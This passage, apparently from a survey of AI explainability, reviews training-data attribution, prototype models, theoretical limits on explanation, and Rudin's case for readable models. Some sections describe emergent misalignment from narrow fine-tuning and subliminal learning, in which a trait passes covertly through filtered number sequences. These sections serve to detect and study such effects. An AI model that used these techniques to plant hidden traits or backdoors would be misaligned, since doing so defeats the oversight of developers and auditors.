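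They also tried the new loss on an existing set of facts, removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Removing TRAK's top documents reduced the model's accuracy on those facts by 8% with the standard loss and 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, making both changes raised the drop from 30% to 46%. Some of the poor results for influence methods therefore come from flaws that researchers can fix. But these tests cover only one-token answers after fine-tuning, and it is hard to choose the best number of tokens to keep without knowing which documents are right.

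### Using a trace to change a model

Developers often want to trace a general tendency rather than a single answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Tracing a single bad answer tends to return texts that share its wording. The method instead traces a direction inside the model that represents a concept such as "evil". In the influence formula, it replaces the gradient of the output with the gradient of *v* · *a*, where *a* is the model's internal state and *v* is the direction. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a simple classifier trained on internal states.

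They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half harmless and half faulty, then removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained. A language model rated how "evil" the retrained models were. Concept Influence did best on all four data sets and took about as long as ordinary influence functions, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A shortcut that measures only how strongly a text activates the direction took 57 seconds. It often did about as well as influence functions, but it doesn't account for whether the model already writes such text. If the model does, training on the text would teach it little.

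Removing high-scoring examples doesn't always work. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In one such example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. They used EK-FAC scores to select the examples rated most helpful or most harmful to declining to answer, changed 2.5% of the data at a time, and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

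| Change to the selected examples | Effect on how often the model declines |
|---|---|
| delete them | weak and inconsistent, sometimes opposite to the prediction |
| double their weight | weak and inconsistent, sometimes opposite to the prediction |
| rewrite their answers to decline | consistent increase |
| rewrite their answers to give an answer | consistent decrease |

Rewriting the selected examples also had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones. The scores therefore seem to identify examples where a new answer would change the model's behaviour. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't explain why the original model declined, because the rewritten answers teach the model something new. The predictions about deletion and weight are more relevant to that question, but they mostly failed.

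Deletion probably worked better for Kowal and colleagues because half of their data pushed the model in the same direction. In an ordinary fine-tuning mixture, removing 2.5% of the data can leave other examples that have the same effect.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A trace is most useful if people can read the examples and see why they mattered. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat",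 although it was never given the instruction about cats.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight further fine-tuning tasks, so it isn't limited to numbers. But it depends on the model, since *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no effect in Ministral.

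Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 13% without one.

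Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Among the runs that beat every control, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their training data differed. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA or shared starting weights, but it is usually small when the starting weights differ.

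Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These draws still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in three small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. Where the preference comes from these frequencies, its cause is a slight excess of some numbers across thousands of sequences, which a list of the ten most influential sequences would not reveal.

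Influence scores can still help locate the signal. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to score number sequences from teacher models with different favourite animals. In Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced the same preference for dogs as training on all of them. The scores separated the data less well for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole sequences were almost useless except for dogs, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

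A different method was usually better at finding the important tokens. It looks for places where teachers with other preferences would have written a different number, but someone investigating an unknown trait would not have those other teachers.

Even a perfect attribution method would return number sequences such as "412, 533, 654". A developer could delete them and retrain the model to check whether the preference for dogs had gone, but nobody could tell from reading the sequences that they were related to dogs.

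### Models built to be traced

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, tried to make tracing easier by changing the model. An ordinary language model's last layer produces a list of numbers *z*, and multiplying this by a matrix *W* gives a score for every possible next token. Their PRISM models split the list into parts:

*z* = *a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + … + *r*

Each *p* is a learned *prototype*, each *a* measures how similar *z* is to that prototype, and *r* is the remainder. Only a few prototypes, often 16, are active at a time, and none can have a negative weight. Multiplying each part by *W* shows how much each prototype adds to each token's score.

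This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but PRISM's training also pulls each prototype towards internal states that real training texts produce. Researchers can then list the training texts closest to each prototype. For example, a model trained on children's stories had to continue "it can be fixed with a little". One prototype favoured "bit", and another favoured words such as "love" and "effort". The training texts nearest to the second prototype were about care, effort and creativity. Prototypes made less sense in models trained without the pull towards real texts. In one such model, the prototype that contributed most to predicting "cake" favoured words like "tiger" and "gorilla".

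Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of comparable ordinary models, and sometimes higher. Influence calculations over prototypes were about 500 times as fast as ordinary ones that used the same amount of memory.

PRISM's main drawback is that developers have to train the model with prototypes from the start. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished model, the prototypes' similarity to real internal states reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 for a model trained with prototypes throughout, so PRISM is of limited use for explaining existing models. The prototypes also leave out part of each prediction. In the children's story model, removing the part they leave out raised the loss from 1.25 to about 1.89, although removing the prototypes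 raised it to about 9.33.

The prototypes explain only the last step, from *z* to the next token. An ordinary transformer computes *z*, and its workings are not much easier to follow than before. The texts nearest to a prototype put the model in a similar state, but researchers would still have to retrain the model without those texts to show that they affected the prediction.

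## Whether the limits are limits of principle

The best logic circuits extracted from language models still disagree with them on many inputs, and influence scores for pretraining are only a little better than guessing. Better methods might fix both problems. But there are four general arguments that no method, however good, could explain large networks in these ways. If they are right, a bank or court that has to explain its decisions should use a simpler model from the start. Rudin (2018) recommends this anyway in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

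### A complete description may be too long

The argument from size has three premises:

1. An explanation of a model has to be right about every input.
2. No short program gives the same outputs as a large network.
3. People can't use a very long description.

A function's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any description much shorter than a model's Kolmogorov complexity is wrong about at least one input. If the description were right about every input, it would be a program that computes the model and is shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible.

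One wrong input may not matter. Suppose a bank's network follows the two-split loan tree, except that it approves anyone who enters a certain 50-digit code. A complete description has to include the code, but the tree is right about everyone who doesn't enter it. An applicant can safely ignore the difference, but a security auditor can't, because she is looking for such codes.

Some functions are so irregular that even approximate descriptions of them have to be long. If a network had 20 yes/no inputs and its outputs followed no pattern, a description that was correct for 75% of the 1,048,576 possible inputs would typically need almost 200,000 bits. But a network like that couldn't predict new cases, so we can't conclude much from this example about networks that can.

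Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that applies even to explanations of a single input. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as one likes. For an input *x* and a correct output *y*, they show that, roughly,

length of the explanation − log Q(*y* | *x*) ≥ C(*y* | *x*)

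Q(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *y*, and C(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The term −log Q is small if the model predicts *y* well. The inequality holds because someone with the explanation can calculate the probabilities and then needs only about −log Q extra bits to pick out *y*. The explanation and these bits together form a program for *y*, so their combined length can't be less than C(*y* | *x*). For example, if the shortest program for *y* is 10,000 bits long and −log Q is 1,000 bits, the explanation needs at least about 9,000 bits.

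This doesn't rule out short explanations of loan decisions. A program that outputs "refuse" is tiny whatever the applicant's records contain, so even a very short explanation satisfies the inequality. It also allows a short explanation when the output is complicated only because it is random. The best model of 100 coin tosses is explained by "each side is equally likely", and the 100 bits of uncertainty account for the rest. Suzuki and Wang show that uncertainty doesn't always account for the remaining complexity.

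The result therefore matters most for long outputs that a good model can largely predict, such as a correct computer program. Even for these outputs, nobody can calculate C in practice. Because programs wrote badly until large language models arrived, Suzuki and Wang suggest that no short program writes good text, which is plausible but not proven.

The usual objection to the argument from size is that explanations can be local, layered or limited to inputs that actually occur. Suzuki and Wang's result rules out a short, complete account of some long outputs, but people often want to know about only one aspect of an output, such as why the model refused a request. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

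People can also use very long descriptions if they are organized in layers. Large operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, but engineers can work on one module without reading the others. It is unclear whether large networks divide as neatly into modules. Superposition, and attention computations that are spread over many heads, suggest that they often don't.

The argument depends most on requiring an explanation to be right about everything. Without that requirement, the argument shows only that a short explanation leaves something out, and we still have to find out whether the missing part is important.

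### Concepts that people lack

According to the argument from vocabulary, a large network may sort its inputs in ways that match no human concept. A faithful rule would then have to use conditions that people can't understand, so it would be no help even if it were short.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. One of their examples is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second Go game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They expect the gap to grow as machines surpass people at more tasks, and they propose inventing new words for machine concepts so that people can understand them. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome.

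One objection is that language models can already label a network's features. A model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description. Researchers then test whether a model that sees only the description can predict when the feature is active. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models test each other's descriptions on up to 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't. In a harder version of the test, the texts that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether the strength of a feature's response can be predicted from a description of at most 20 words.

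Early labels were mostly poor. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI first automated the procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 units of a GPT-2 model. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Sparse features should be easier to label than single units.

Even a good score can mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and its description correctly classifies 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones. The description would score 90% on a test with equal numbers of each. But in ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the tokens that fit the description would activate the feature, so a rule that replaced the feature with its description would usually be wrong when it applied. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a description that performs well may fail when the data change.

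Another objection is that people can learn new concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and got better at solving such positions. This is encouraging, but Hewitt and colleagues note that all four had won world titles and that the researchers specifically looked for teachable concepts. The result doesn't show that most machine concepts are teachable, or that ordinary players could learn them.

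A model can also help to explain its own concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new words from examples without changing its other parameters, then asked it what the words meant. It described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked the descriptions by putting them in a prompt and measuring whether they had the intended effect on the model's behaviour. Some words had that effect even though they seemed to people to be unrelated to the concept. A description can therefore change the model's behaviour as intended without helping people understand the concept.

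It is fairly plausible that networks use some concepts we lack. The argument depends on the much stronger premise that we couldn't learn them, and there is little evidence for or against that premise.

### Many explanations that fit equally well

Several rules can fit the same model or the same data. The argument from plurality is that if many conflicting explanations fit equally well, none of them is *the* explanation.

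Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. In a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units, they tried every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit and 45,543 in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

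As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 working circuits.

These results may partly reflect a weak test. A network can contain several circuits that could each perform the task alone, so a circuit that works by itself may not be the one the network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts of the network they leave out. They also tried preferring the simplest explanation, but this didn't narrow the candidates to one. Whether language models have the same problem is unknown.

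The main objection is that the competing explanations may not differ in ways that matter. All 45,543 explanations correctly predict the network's output, so any of them will do for someone who only wants to predict it. But an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour by editing a unit needs to know what that unit does, and the explanations differ on this.

Competing models of the same data can also agree on some cases. Any tree of the loan tree's form fits the eight past applicants if its income threshold is above 30 and at most 40, and its debt threshold is above 20 and at most 30. All these trees approve someone who earns 50 and owes 10, but they disagree about Ines, who earns 37. If the income thresholds are spread evenly over their range, 70% of the trees approve her. The bank could tell her that its records are consistent with either decision.

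Researchers do something similar for larger models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that equally accurate models of gene activity differ in which genes are important, and cites work that reports a range of importance for each variable across many good models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes methods for finding variables that are consistently more important than others. But these methods explain the data better than they explain any particular model. Learning that most good models use debt doesn't help a refused applicant if the bank's own model does not use it.

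Counterfactual explanations vary in the same way. The one-unit loan network narrowly refuses Ines, who could get approved by earning just over $500 more or by owing just over $500 less. Rudin notes that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ between people, since some can pay off debt more easily than they can raise their income. Still, either change would widen the gap between Ines's income and her debt by more than $500, which is what approval requires.

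The argument therefore depends on the premise that a good explanation must be unique. This requirement is too strict for prediction and for most advice to applicants, but it is more reasonable for repairing a model.

### Behaviour that rests on too many examples

The argument from dispersal concerns training data. If a behaviour depends on a huge number of examples, no short list of examples explains it.

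The premise about dispersal is probably true of much of what language models do. In the earlier example of a million texts whose influence falls slowly with rank, the top 250,000 are needed to account for half the total. Even a perfect attribution method couldn't shorten that list, which is too long for anyone to read.

However, a large group can have a short description. A candidate may win an election by 100,000 votes, so no single vote made the difference, but "she won because the cities supported her" can still be a good explanation. Likewise, one language model couldn't learn arithmetic without worked examples in its training data, and "it learned from worked examples" briefly describes a great many texts. Kowal and colleagues avoid relying on single answers in another way, by tracing a concept inside the model.

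This reply works only if someone can find the right group of training examples. Researchers can't test every possible group, so they usually have to guess which property matters and check by retraining the model. A description of the group may also leave its connection to the model's behavior unclear, as with the number sequences that made a model favor dogs.

The weak premise is that an explanation in terms of training data must list individual examples. Without that premise, the spread of influence across many examples makes explanations harder to find and check, but it doesn't rule them out.

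### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read. By a black box, she means a model that is either too complicated to understand or secret. She gives several reasons:

- An explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong about a tenth of cases, and people can't tell which ones.
- An explanation may use different features from the model. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model that used race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Rudin says this didn't show that COMPAS itself uses race, since race is correlated with age and criminal history.
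- An explanation can leave out too much. A map of where an image classifier "looks" can be almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".
- People can't easily combine a black box's output with other information. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this.
- Complicated models invite mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain an error.

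Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds the list that minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if this lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

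The comparison is good evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence against neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its problem is secrecy, since Rudin says it would apparently be readable if its owner published it.

She also overstates the first point when she writes that explanations "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. "Carl's income is below 35" is a sufficient reason for the loan tree's refusal, so it is right about every applicant it covers, yet it couldn't replace the tree. But for large networks, such reasons can be very long and hard to find.

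People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model, as the experiment with apartment prices showed. They also can't tell from reading it which training records mattered, though they can quickly retrain a small model without certain records to check.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that the readable models she proposes must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables with meaningful columns. She explains why in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). If two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can predict everyone correctly, and many models come close to the best possible accuracy. Having so many good models makes it hard to single out one explanation, but it also makes a readable model easier to find, because some of them are likely to be simple.

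This argument requires noisy outcomes and a class of simple models flexible enough to approximate the complicated ones. Rudin has in mind optimised trees and *generalised additive models*, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add the results. An additive model can show risk falling with age and then levelling off, which a straight line can't. But it can't compute XOR, where the effect of each input depends entirely on the other. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when such interactions dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from neural networks often do worse than XGBoost, a popular method for boosted trees.

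*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable models with black boxes on seven data sets, using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points below the best black box. On the other two, the gap was 9.8 and 19 points. XNNTab, the paper's own model, scored within about two points of the best black box on six data sets and 6.4 points below it on the seventh. But it is a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, so its readability depends on how well people can describe its features. The comparison also leaves out additive models, so it may overstate how much performance Rudin's approach would lose.

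Black-box models for tabular data have also improved. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets and found that recent neural networks did as well as boosted trees or better, and that combining models could greatly improve results. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of readable model on 216 data sets. A type of additive model and symbolic regression did best at predicting numbers. Methods that try to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

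Rudin conceded in 2025 that very complex networks dominate for images and text. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She had earlier claimed only that designers can build *some* interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The same seems true of text. PRISM models are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but their prototypes explain only the last step of each prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also describes language models designed to be interpretable, but its method for tracing outputs to training data finds similar texts and doesn't estimate what the model would output without them. Nobody has built a language model that performs as well as the best ones and that people can read the way they read a small decision tree.

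Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker law seems easier to justify. Even among seven tables, the accuracy lost by using a readable model ranges from almost nothing to 19 points, so a court or bank can't know how much it would lose until somebody has tried one on its data.
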